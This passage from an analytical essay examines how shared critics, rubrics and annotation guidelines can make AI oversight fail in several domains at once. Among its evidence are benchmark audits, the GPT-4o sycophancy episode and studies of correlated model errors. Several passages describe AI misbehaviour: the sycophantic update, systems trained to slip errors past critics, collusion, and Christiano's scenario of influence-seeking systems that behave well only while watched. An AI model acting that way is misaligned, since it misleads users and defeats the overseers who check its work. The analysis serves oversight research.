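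The method can still produce useful training data. Li and colleagues used RubricHub to raise a 14-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score from 22.8 to 69.3, above the 67.2 they cite for GPT-5. But HealthBench also grades by rubric, mostly on whether answers include certain content. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a model can score higher on HealthBench's rubrics while judges without those rubrics rate its answers slightly lower.

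*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures what models leave out when they write rubrics, using 1,147 pairs of answers from chat, coding, science and mathematics, instruction following and safety. For each request, two people separately wrote criteria without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged them. AI judges then chose the better answer, first with criteria they wrote themselves and then with the human criteria. Zhang and colleagues report a 27% gap in accuracy in favour of the human rubrics. Spending more computing power on the models' own rubrics brought diminishing returns.

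The models had most trouble with requirements that a request implies but doesn't state, such as rest breaks and accessible routes on a walking tour for elderly people. The warfarin question and the automatic logins in the earlier examples are also implied requirements. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs, and in many of them the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, so the gap on ordinary requests is probably smaller. We also can't tell from an average over five fields whether the criteria missing in code resemble those missing in safety.

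Some evidence suggests that the gaps depend on which model writes the rubric. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites GER-Eval, a study which found that rubrics were consistent within one model but differed considerably between models. If that holds across fields, a developer who has one model write every rubric would give its doctors and engineers similar blind spots. Using a different model for each field would make those blind spots less alike. But the survey also reports that models generally favour surface features such as format and length, and neglect feasibility and safety limits. Using different models would do little to correct this shared tendency.

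Some systems go further and reuse individual criteria. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a bank of 1,024 criteria from which software selects the relevant ones for each request. About 36% are generic, such as accuracy and coverage, and the software uses them in several domains. Another 33 concern safety, and the software applied them 14,603 times, or about 442 times each. A badly worded criterion in such a bank could distort hundreds of judgements, but a developer who noticed the mistake could correct them all with one edit.

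More specific rubrics avoid some of this. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared human-written rubrics at different levels of detail, and those written for each question were the most accurate at separating good answers from worse ones.

### Faulty tests for everyone's code

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, shows how long a fault in shared criteria can persist. It contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. An AI system reads a description of a problem and changes the code, then a computer runs tests that the system can't see. The system passes only if the code passes every test. Each test is like a criterion in a rubric, and the computer almost never misapplies it, so almost any error in the result comes from the criteria themselves.

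Experts had checked the grading criteria in SWE-bench Verified with unusual care. OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 problems from an earlier version. Three engineers reviewed each problem independently, and 93 developers took part in total, according to Epoch AI's guide *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark on new models, had still estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%.

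The true figure was higher. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Even if every problem outside the audit was sound, that is 16% of the whole benchmark.

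In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem was to make a program's diagrams show type information, but its tests tried to import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentioned. A correct solution that gave the function another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description didn't call for. For example, one description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

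Developers routinely reported results on the benchmark when they announced new models, so the same tests rejected correct solutions from every developer's models. Comparing results between companies therefore wouldn't have exposed the fault. The faults also distorted the ranking, because models that had seen the problems during training could supply details that the tests required. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one of them, the model's reasoning showed that it had recalled the name of a required parameter from the project's release notes.

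OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It later audited that one too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Both benchmarks took their tests from changes that programmers had made to real projects. The programmers wrote those tests to check their own solutions, not every possible solution, so switching benchmarks didn't remove the source of the fault. Some tests in SWE-Bench Pro also checked too little and let incomplete solutions pass.

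Both benchmarks cover only programming, so they are evidence of a fault that many developers shared, but not of one that spread from code to medicine. The second audit also compared two ways of finding such faults. In one, AI agents investigated suspicious tasks and a researcher made the final decision, identifying 200 broken tasks out of 731. Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task, forming their own view before reading the AI's analysis, and identified 249.

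## Do common annotation guidelines remove errors or make them uniform?

A scoring method is reliable if different people would give the same work the same score, and valid if the score reflects what it is supposed to measure. The hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified were reliable but not valid, because they gave the same result on every run but sometimes rejected correct code.

Developers write annotation guidelines partly to make reviewers more consistent, but consistent reviewers aren't always more accurate. In an invented example, four doctors score the answer about the sore knee out of 10. The answer deserves a 4 because it recommends ibuprofen without asking about other medicines. The guideline lists deductions for a missing dose or a confusing layout, but doesn't mention other medicines.

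| | Doctor A | Doctor B | Doctor C | Doctor D | Average score | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the guideline | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| With the guideline | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7.5 | 3.5 |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores falls from five points to one, yet the doctors are as wrong on average as before. The guideline removed most of their personal noise but left their shared error in place. It also made Doctor A less accurate. She was the only one who had noticed the missing question, but the guideline, like the original rubric, gave her no grounds to deduct points for it. A developer who measured only agreement would count her new score as an improvement.

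### Rules for judging hateful posts

Detailed guidelines can greatly increase agreement among annotators. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20. All three groups judged whether the same 200 Twitter posts were hateful, each with different instructions.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' κ |
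|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' κ (kappa) allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The annotators who gave their personal views agreed 73.9% of the time. They would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance, because most of their labels fell into one category, so their actual agreement was only a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

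The short definition made no clear difference. The two groups without detailed guidelines did not differ systematically in which posts their members disagreed on, and Röttger and colleagues suggest that annotators with little instruction tend to apply their own views. If a developer's only instruction to doctors and engineers is to reward answers that are correct, complete and clear, it may therefore do little to make their judgments uniform, whether uniformity would help or harm.

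The experiment measured agreement, not correctness, and the two are hard to separate in this task. When a social media company wants to know whether a post breaks its policy, the policy largely determines the right answer, so an annotator who applies it properly can't be far wrong. But ibuprofen is dangerous for a man on warfarin whatever the guideline contains. Reviewers of AI answers judge both matters the developer can decide, such as how blunt its system should be, and matters of fact, such as which drugs are safe together.

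Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement between annotators as a reason to act, because it means that someone has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate. Disagreement can expose a gap in the guidelines when annotators fill it in different ways. If they fill it in the same way, as three of the four doctors did when they overlooked the missing question, they may agree well enough that nobody looks for a problem. Explicit instructions don't always remove a shared bias. In an earlier study cited by Röttger and colleagues, targeted prompts reduced racial bias in judgements of hate speech but did not eliminate it.

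### Rubrics in education

Teachers have used rubrics for much longer than AI developers have, and researchers have mostly studied whether rubrics make teachers agree. Reddy and Andrade's *A review of rubric use in higher education* (2010) concluded that rubrics can lead to a relatively common interpretation of students' work, but called for more attention to validity. Jonsson and Svingby's *The use of scoring rubrics* (2007) is often cited as evidence that rubrics make marking more reliable, and Jeong (2015) also cites it for the point that empirical studies have largely focused on reliability. Humphry and Heldsinger (2014) found surprisingly little research on whether rubrics capture the skills they are supposed to measure.

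In *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, Rezaei and Lovorn (2010) could check this because they wrote the essays themselves. One essay was fluent but cited no sources and didn't properly answer a question about economic globalisation. The other answered every part of the question and cited proper sources, but contained 20 deliberate errors in spelling, grammar and structure. University students, many of them already working as teachers, each graded one of the essays, first without a rubric and then with one that gave only 10 of its 100 points for writing mechanics.

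With the rubric, the fluent essay averaged 68.2 and the correct one 58.8. The fluent essay even scored higher on understanding the topic. Raters gave it an average of 8.6 out of 15 for citing sources, almost as many points as the correct essay, which did cite some, and at least one rater gave it 22 out of 15. Marks also varied more with the rubric, with standard deviations of 14 to 15 points, up from 10 to 13 without it.

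The size of the fluent essay's lead is doubtful, because one of Rezaei and Lovorn's tables lists 287 raters for that essay, while the group figures add up to only 156. Using the group figures reduces the lead from over nine points to about four. But these figures also show what changed when raters used the rubric.

| | Education students: fluent essay | Education students: correct essay | Business students: fluent essay | Business students: correct essay |
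|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rubric | 79.6 | 72.8 | 67.8 | 73.1 |
| With the rubric | 68.0 | 58.5 | 58.4 | 59.2 |

Education students scored the fluent essay 6.8 points higher than the correct one without the rubric and 9.5 points higher with it. Business students scored the correct essay 5.3 points higher without the rubric but less than one point higher with it. Different people graded the two essays, so these shifts may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the rubric made raters less swayed by good prose. This bias is troubling for human review of AI output, which rarely contains spelling mistakes even when it is wrong.

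The conditions were unfavourable to the rubric, however. Almost none of the raters had been trained to use it, all of them had formed an impression of the essay before seeing the rubric, and they considered it too broad. Panadero and Jonsson (2020), in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, complain that several critics rely on anecdotes and personal experience, and ask for more empirical tests of the limits of rubrics. A trained rater with a more specific rubric might have noticed that the fluent essay had no citations.

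### When people copy the examples

Guidelines usually include examples, which can narrow people's attention even if every example is sound. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 language benchmarks with test items written by crowdworkers. For each benchmark, they identified the most common word pattern in the instructions' examples and searched for it in the workers' items.

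On average, the pattern appeared in 72.7% of the examples in the instructions and 60.5% of the collected items. Some workers used it more often than it appeared in their instructions. In Quoref, which tests whether a model can tell whom or what a passage refers to, about 36% of the example questions used the phrase "What is the name", compared with about 59% of the collected questions.

To check whether people would have asked these questions anyway, Parmar and colleagues had ten people write five questions for each of two benchmarks, with and without examples in the instructions. Of the questions about the duration of events, 68% used "how long" with examples and 38% without. For Quoref, the pattern appeared in 32% of questions with examples and 8% without. Ten people is a small sample, but the differences are large.

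The repetition also made AI models look more capable than they were. Parmar and colleagues trained models on seven of the benchmarks and compared their scores on items that did and did not follow the pattern.

| Training data | Smaller models: pattern items | Smaller models: other items | Larger models: pattern items | Larger models: other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only items with the pattern | 55.9 | 42.2 | 54.5 | 50.0 |
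| All items | 56.4 | 52.4 | 54.8 | 53.4 |

Small models trained on all the items scored about 7% lower on items without the pattern than on items with it, and larger models scored about 3% lower. The gap was much wider when the training data contained only items with the pattern, so the difficulty of the other items doesn't fully explain it. The larger models showed no consistent gap across benchmarks, and even they were small by current standards, so today's systems may be less affected.

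The crowdworkers wrote questions and did not judge answers, so the study is only indirect evidence about reviewers. But if all of a guideline's examples of bad medical advice involve wrong doses, reviewers may look mainly for wrong doses. An ordinary quality check might not expose this. The test items in the 14 benchmarks contained the patterns about as often as the training items did, because both came from the same instructions. Similarly, if a developer tested its reviewers on the guideline's examples, the reviewers could do well and still miss other kinds of bad advice.

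Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each annotator a different random sample from a growing pool of varied examples. A developer could do this while keeping the rules the same for everyone.

### The case for one guideline

Without a common guideline, an answer's score depends partly on who reviews it. Most of the differences between the annotators who judged hateful posts by their own views are useless to a company that wants to enforce one policy, and detailed rules removed most of them. A developer that trains a reward model on inconsistent scores has a similar problem, because the model learns from noise from individual reviewers as well as from real differences in quality.

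A written rule is also easier to challenge than a private habit. If four doctors overlook the same problem because they follow the same guideline, an investigator can read the guideline instead of asking each doctor for their own reasons. Röttger and colleagues count this visibility as a benefit of explicit guidelines. But outsiders benefit only if they can see the rules, and it was a whistleblower who shared the 300-page guidelines that Facebook's moderators used.

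Tracing an error back to a rule also requires a record of which guideline annotators applied to each item. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that they usually don't keep one, and proposes that they report the relevant guidelines along with each label. If a rule about painkillers then turned out to be wrong, the developer could find every judgement that relied on it and ask reviewers to look at those answers again.

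A developer can correct a common guideline once for everyone, as with a shared critic or bank of criteria, but only if somebody notices the fault and acts on it. For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 experts about labelling data for automated driving. They identified 18 recurring types of error, including insufficient guidance, ambiguous instructions and a missing feedback loop. One expert blamed the missing feedback loop for mistakes that teams kept repeating.

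Another expert pointed out that nobody can write explicit guidelines for situations that are still unknown. For instance, it was unclear whether a pedestrian on a scooter counted as relevant. If annotators disagree about the scooter, their disagreement at least shows that the guideline needs a new rule. A common guideline is therefore more useful for faults that someone has already found than for omissions that seem natural to everyone.

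### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI publishes principles for how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes these as the baseline from which the company shapes its models' behaviour. The Model Spec is also a common guideline for people, since the company's expert testers consider whether a new model is in line with the spec's values.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April to limit the harm, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

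OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company made before the release.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | No failure reported |
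| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model | Thumbs up or down, preferences between answers, and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Whether the model felt helpful, respectful and in line with the Model Spec | Some testers said it felt slightly off |

OpenAI writes that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, which could mean that nobody asked the testers to look for it or that none of them identified it by name. The testers had a broad brief, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. None of the evaluations required for release tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance. The company released the update because the users who tried it had responded well, and later called this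 the wrong decision.

Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It promised to treat problems in areas such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to evaluate more thoroughly whether its models follow the Model Spec, and it planned an optional early trial for some users.

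### A shared omission or several weak tests?

OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, so the guideline was not at fault. OpenAI left sycophancy out when it turned its principles into tests, and no evaluation in the release process measured it. Neither good results in mathematics, coding and safety nor more tests of the same kinds could have revealed the problem.

The A/B test had a different weakness, which more closely resembles a common cause. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to training as a reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also thought that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. The A/B test also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the same preference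 for agreeable answers could both make the model more sycophantic and help it pass the test. People who read the conversations without being flattered themselves might have judged them differently.

The expert testers are an exception to this account of shared failure. They had the loosest instructions of any check and came closest to detecting the problem, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval. It could have stopped the release if it had treated the testers' vague unease as a reason to investigate. The episode therefore involved an omission common to the formal evaluations, a bias common to training and the A/B test, and a poor decision about whom to believe. Tests with unrelated weaknesses would have been less likely to miss the same behaviour, so "several weak tests" understates the problem.

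## Would one critic's weaknesses reach many domains at the same time?

Reviewers in several domains may all stop catching serious errors on the same day, but the harm comes later, and people may take even longer to discover the cause.

A weakness in a shared critic can affect several domains from the same day, even if the resulting harms occur and are discovered at different times. Suppose a developer updates its critic on 1 March, and the new version no longer objects when an answer fails to ask for a missing fact. From that day, the doctor and the engineer both approve such answers. The script that deletes inactive accounts runs in April, and customers complain within hours. The man with the sore knee bleeds in June. His hospital records the bleed as a known risk of warfarin, and nobody connects it with the AI system's advice until researchers compare thousands of cases two years later.

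Oversight failures that began years apart can also be discovered together, which would make them look simultaneous in the news. Two critics may develop unrelated faults in different years, and a single cyberattack may then expose both. An investigation into faulty code may also lead a developer to reread its old medical reviews and find a second, older fault there.

### Failures with a shared shock

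The beta-factor model gives the chance that domains fail together but no dates. The Marshall–Olkin model, named after the statisticians Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin, adds them. Each domain i would fail by itself at a random time Tᵢ. A shared shock arrives at a random time S and disables every domain that still works. A domain fails at whichever time comes first:

Fᵢ = min(Tᵢ, S)

Each event has a constant rate, and a rate of λ per year means an average wait of 1/λ years. If two domains have rates λ₁ and λ₂ of their own and the shock has rate μ, the chance that they fail at the same moment is

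P(F₁ = F₂) = μ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + μ)

because the shock has to arrive before either domain fails alone.

If two domains each fail on their own at a rate of 0.1 a year, and a shared failure hits both at a rate of 0.05 a year, the chance that they fail at once is 0.05/0.25, or 20%. The other 80% of the time, one domain fails first and the other works for another 6.7 years on average, so its reviewers have time to learn from the first failure. With five such domains, the chance that all five fail at once is 9%, because one of them will probably fail alone first, but the chance that at least two fail at once is 45%.

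Progress in AI could change this balance. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic model of markets for expert services, assumes that as AI becomes more capable, individual errors disappear faster than common ones. Suppose each domain's own shock rate falls from 0.1 to 0.02 per year, while the shared rate falls only from 0.05 to 0.03. Each domain then lasts an average of 20 years before failing, instead of 6.7, but two domains fail together 43% of the time instead of 20%. Both kinds of shock have still become rarer, so a rising share of simultaneous failures does not mean that oversight is getting worse.

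A real shock may not reach every domain. If it disables each domain independently with a probability of one half, the original 20% falls to about 5%. Failures can also cluster without a shock. If AI systems improve quickly in every domain, they may surpass the reviewers in several domains within a year, even if each domain has its own critic. A cluster of failures therefore does not by itself show that a shared critic caused it.

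### What could act as a shock?

The simplest shock is a change to the critic. For each answer, CriticGPT's software generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

McAleese and colleagues could change the length modifier without retraining the critic. The four values they tried produced critiques with an average of two, three, four and five quoted passages, each with a comment. Longer critiques caught more bugs but also raised more false objections. If a developer cut the average from four comments to two because reviewers were tired of false objections, reviewers in every domain would lose some correct objections at the same time.

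A new AI system can lead to missed errors in several domains at once, even if the critics stay the same. Hospitals and software companies may adopt a new model in the same month, and it may make a kind of error that no critic has learned to flag. CriticGPT learned mostly from bugs that contractors had planted in short pieces of code, and McAleese and colleagues warn that these differ considerably from the errors models make naturally. Using different critics would not protect two domains from an error that is new to both.

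A developer might also train an AI system against the critic by rewarding answers that draw no objections. The system may then learn to make errors the critic doesn't flag. When contractors planted bugs for CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues asked them to check that a critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The resulting bugs were subtler, and the research team also found them harder to spot. An AI system that learned to get past a critic might likewise produce errors that people struggle to notice.

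Such a system would still have to learn the trick in each domain. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with planted biases, a model exploited some of the biases in both domains and others in only one.

### Does a weakness in code come with a weakness in medicine?

CriticGPT is some evidence that a critic's abilities carry over between domains. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same checkpoint, as did their reward models. But CriticGPT found many bugs in ChatGPT's code, so the two models didn't keep all the same weaknesses.

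When CriticGPT objected to answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which were not for coding tasks, second reviewers lowered the rating substantially 24% of the time. In a separate test without critiques, second reviewers did so 6% of the time.

These percentages are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic objected to. If it objected to a quarter of all the answers, it would have lowered the ratings of 6% of them, no more than an ordinary second reading. Some objections may also have persuaded reviewers to mark down good answers. The result still suggests that one critic can be useful in several domains, but it doesn't show whether the critic overlooks the same kinds of problem in each.

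Research on AI judges comes a little closer to that question. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, tested 18 models from six families. For each pair of models, they measured how much more often both failed the same question than its difficulty would predict:

BEI = average of aʷ × (YᵢYⱼ − pᵢpⱼ)

Yᵢ is 1 if model i fails the question and 0 if it doesn't, and pᵢ is its usual chance of failing a question of that difficulty. The proportion of other models that answer correctly is a, and w sets how much extra weight easy questions get. If two models each fail 5% of easy questions and their failures are independent, both will fail only about one in 400, so frequent joint failures on such questions strongly suggest a common weakness.

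Pairs of models with higher resemblance scores also tended to be too generous when judging each other's wrong answers. The correlation was 0.51 on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, and 0.44 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems that Kuai and colleagues had not used to calculate the scores. The scores therefore have some predictive value beyond the questions used to calculate them. But MMLU-Pro also includes mathematics, so MATH-500 does not cover a new subject. The correlation also compares pairs of models, so it does not show whether a single critic would fail in both medicine and code.

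Critics' test results vary considerably across fields. Earlier benchmarks such as CriticEval scored model-written critiques. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had experts mark the errors in long solutions, then tested whether eight models could identify the same errors. The table shows the best model's result for each kind of material.

| Material | Errors the best model identified | Errors human experts identified |
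|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 80% | 34% (one clinician) |
| Surgery | 82% | 85% (majority of three clinicians) |
| Law | 82% | 59% |
| Graduate-level science | 69% | not tested |
| Mathematics | 87% | not tested |
| Arguments about whether code is correct | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments about code with the right verdict but wrong reasons | 40% | 26% |
| Lojban, an invented language | 87% | 87% |

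The best model varied by domain, so a developer who used one critic for all of them would see larger differences between domains. OpenAI's o3 led in medicine, science and code. The smaller o3-mini did very poorly on law, as did GPT-4o, although the legal sample was small. The ranking of Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini reversed between science and code. If every domain had relied on o3-mini, problems might have appeared in law well before they appeared in the other domains.

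Critics may have a more general weakness in spotting bad reasoning that leads to the right conclusion. Recchia and colleagues found that both models and human annotators often overlooked subtle errors in such arguments. They tested this only in code, but a critic could have similar trouble with a medical answer that recommends a suitable drug for a poor reason. The eight models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer critics probably miss fewer errors and may be strongest and weakest in different domains.

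Reviewers are another source of variation. Sonnet's help lowered committee accuracy by 27 points on one of Shi and colleagues' datasets and raised it by more than 30 on another. A reviewer with local expertise may notice what the critic misses, but developers can't assume that reviewers will have that expertise. McAleese and colleagues observed that some of their contractors had years of Python experience but did not know the libraries the code used.

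To test this directly, researchers would give one group of reviewers in medicine, code and law a shared critic and give a comparable group separate critics. They would then introduce new kinds of error over several months and count how often the fields failed together in each group. None of these studies makes that comparison, so the shared rate in the Marshall–Olkin model remains a guess.

### Would separate critics keep the failures apart?

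If the hospital and the software company bought critics from different developers, an update to one critic would no longer change the other. But the two critics might still share many weaknesses.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models answering four-option questions on Helm, a public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different developers. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues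 knew of no public link between them.

The researchers also simulated a job market to see how this could affect separate organisations. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for one type of job, about a fifth of the applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had picked applicants independently at random, this would have happened to about 0.3% of them. Some applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so not every rejection was necessarily an error, but using different models did not make the firms' decisions independent.

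Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a version of κ, the measure of agreement beyond chance, that allows for accuracy. If two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions and their errors are independent, they should agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or about 65% of the questions. If they actually agree on 75%, κ is about 0.28. (The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option.)

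Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, overall and within individual subject categories. Models used as judges also favoured models that resembled them. A large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model right on 71% of questions and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B right on 67%, even though Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice questions with known answers, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

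The difficulty of the questions may explain much of these results. Two models that answer easy questions and fail hard ones will share errors even if they have nothing else in common, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of software. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards and found that the excess correlation shrank substantially after accounting for difficulty, and became slightly negative for some pairs. Nikhil Garg co-wrote both this paper and the earlier one by Kim and colleagues.

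But allowing for difficulty can also hide a real resemblance. Researchers have to infer how hard a question is from the number of models that fail it, so a weakness common to every model looks like a hard question. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, their errors seemed unrelated. The correlation appeared only as they added other developers' models to the comparison. They could not tell whether the Helm models' errors are mostly independent or the models are so alike that the method fails to detect it. (Goel and colleagues had looked at difficulty too, and found only slightly more similarity on harder questions.)

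An error that both critics miss is just as dangerous for a doctor or an engineer whether the critics missed it because they had similar training or because it is hard to find. The cause matters more when someone chooses a second critic, because one with different training could help in the first case but probably wouldn't in the second. The reviewers' safety would then depend on whether people also find those errors hard to spot.

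Later studies also find substantial overlap in errors, although they don't settle this dispute. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine AI judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In about half of these joint mistakes, the judges reported a contradiction where there was none. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove their shared errors. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three AI models, and cited a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

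Recent models still share some very specific errors. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five leading models, released between October 2025 and March 2026, on programming requests. All five invented the same 104 software package names. An attacker could register some of these names and publish malicious code under them. A critic based on any of the five models might accept such a name because its own model invents it too. But a simple program can check the official registry and report that the package doesn't exist. No registry lists the facts a patient forgot to mention, so the same weakness in a critic could do lasting harm in medicine but almost none in code.

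### Could harm come together when blindness did not?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a sudden and widespread failure of this sort in *What failure looks like* (2019). In his scenario, society hands more and more work to AI systems, some of which have learned to seek influence. These systems behave well in ordinary conditions because people would correct or replace them if they didn't. Then a war, cyberattack or natural disaster causes serious disruption. A few systems fail and make the disruption worse, which pushes other systems further from their training conditions until they fail too. Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure and thinks people might be unable to recover from it.

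In this scenario, reviewers could have stopped catching the dangerous behaviour years apart, without sharing a critic, and the harm would still arrive within days. In the Marshall–Olkin model, one shock disables every domain directly, whereas in Christiano's, each failure makes the next more likely. Christiano's account requires systems that depend on one another, as a hospital's scheduling system might depend on a supplier's software, and AI systems that behave well only until they can get away with misbehaving. He doesn't estimate how strong the connections between systems are, so his scenario is a reason to worry about simultaneous harm but weak evidence of how likely it is.

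Safety methods may also fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) starts from defence in depth, the practice of using several protections so that one can work when another fails. The value of this practice depends on how often the protections fail together.

Dung and Mai considered seven safety methods and seven conditions that might defeat them. They judged RLHF vulnerable to five of these conditions, including AI so capable that people can't judge its work accurately, and a world in which judging a piece of work is hardly easier than doing it. Two other methods, replacing some or all human feedback with feedback from an AI model and training a strong model on a weaker one's judgements, had much the same vulnerabilities. For these two, however, the danger from AI progress was a sudden jump in capability, and they were also vulnerable to collusion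 between AI systems. A developer that used all three methods would therefore gain less protection than the number of methods suggests. A jump in capability could also weaken review in medicine, code and law at the same time, whether or not their reviewers shared a critic.

Some methods shared far fewer weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, while representation engineering directly changes a model's internal workings. The only clear threat to both was that a model might learn the wrong lesson from its safety training and behave dangerously in new situations. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining the two methods.

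However, Dung and Mai count a condition as a failure mode if it gives a method a non-negligible chance of failing, so two methods with identical failure modes could still fail at different times. They call their analysis exploratory and base it on argument rather than experiments. Some of their verdicts are also unsettled. Their table lists iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a task into parts for AI systems, as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. Goel and colleagues mention one piece of experimental support. Researchers had proposed unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, as a complement to training the model to refuse dangerous requests, but later work found that the two have similar effects.

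### Discovery and central repair

A software bug may surface within hours, while a flaw in a contract may go unnoticed until the parties have a dispute. People would therefore discover a critic's weaknesses at different times if each domain had its own. But when all domains share one weakness, people in the domain where errors surface soonest may discover it, and the developer can then correct the critic for every domain.

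A hypothetical example illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose a fault in a critic takes, on average, one month to cause a noticeable incident in code, one year in medicine and two years in law, and that these times are random and independent.

| Domain | Average time exposed to a separate fault | Average time exposed to a shared fault with central repair |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 1 month | 27 days |
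| Medicine | 12 months | 27 days |
| Law | 24 months | 27 days |

The three domains are exposed for a total of 37 months if their faults are separate, but less than three months if they share one fault, even though reviewers in all three then lose their protection on the same day. In this example, simultaneous failure does much less harm than three separate failures, unless losing all three checks at once is itself very harmful.

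The advantage depends on somebody recognising the cause. A company whose script deleted the wrong accounts will restore them and correct the script, but it may never ask why the critic approved the script. If engineers trace only one incident in ten to the critic, the average exposure rises from 27 days to more than four months. If the fault doesn't show in code, it takes an average of eight months for someone in medicine or law to discover it. The developer also has to see that the fault is general, because a correction that only teaches the critic to check for automatic logins won't protect a patient on warfarin.

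Correcting the critic doesn't undo the judgements reviewers made while it was faulty, and an AI system may already have learned from them. As with a faulty guideline, people would have to review the affected answers again. A model could help choose which ones to check first, as McAleese and colleagues' reward model did for old ChatGPT training data. The corrected critic also reaches every domain on the same day, so a mistake in the correction could cause new errors in all of them at once.

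## How can shared error be detected and reduced without giving up the help?

Agreement among reviewers can't reveal a mistake they all make, as the example of the four doctors and their guideline showed. To find such a mistake, a developer needs to test the reviewers on answers whose faults it already knows.

### Planting errors in several domains

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes an exercise that tests whether a person can recognise mistakes in AI-generated advice. The paper uses healthcare as its example and argues that organisations should make such drills a standard part of risk management. A drill in one hospital can show that its doctors follow bad advice, but to learn whether doctors and engineers fail for the same reason, a developer would have to run the drill in both domains and vary the critic.

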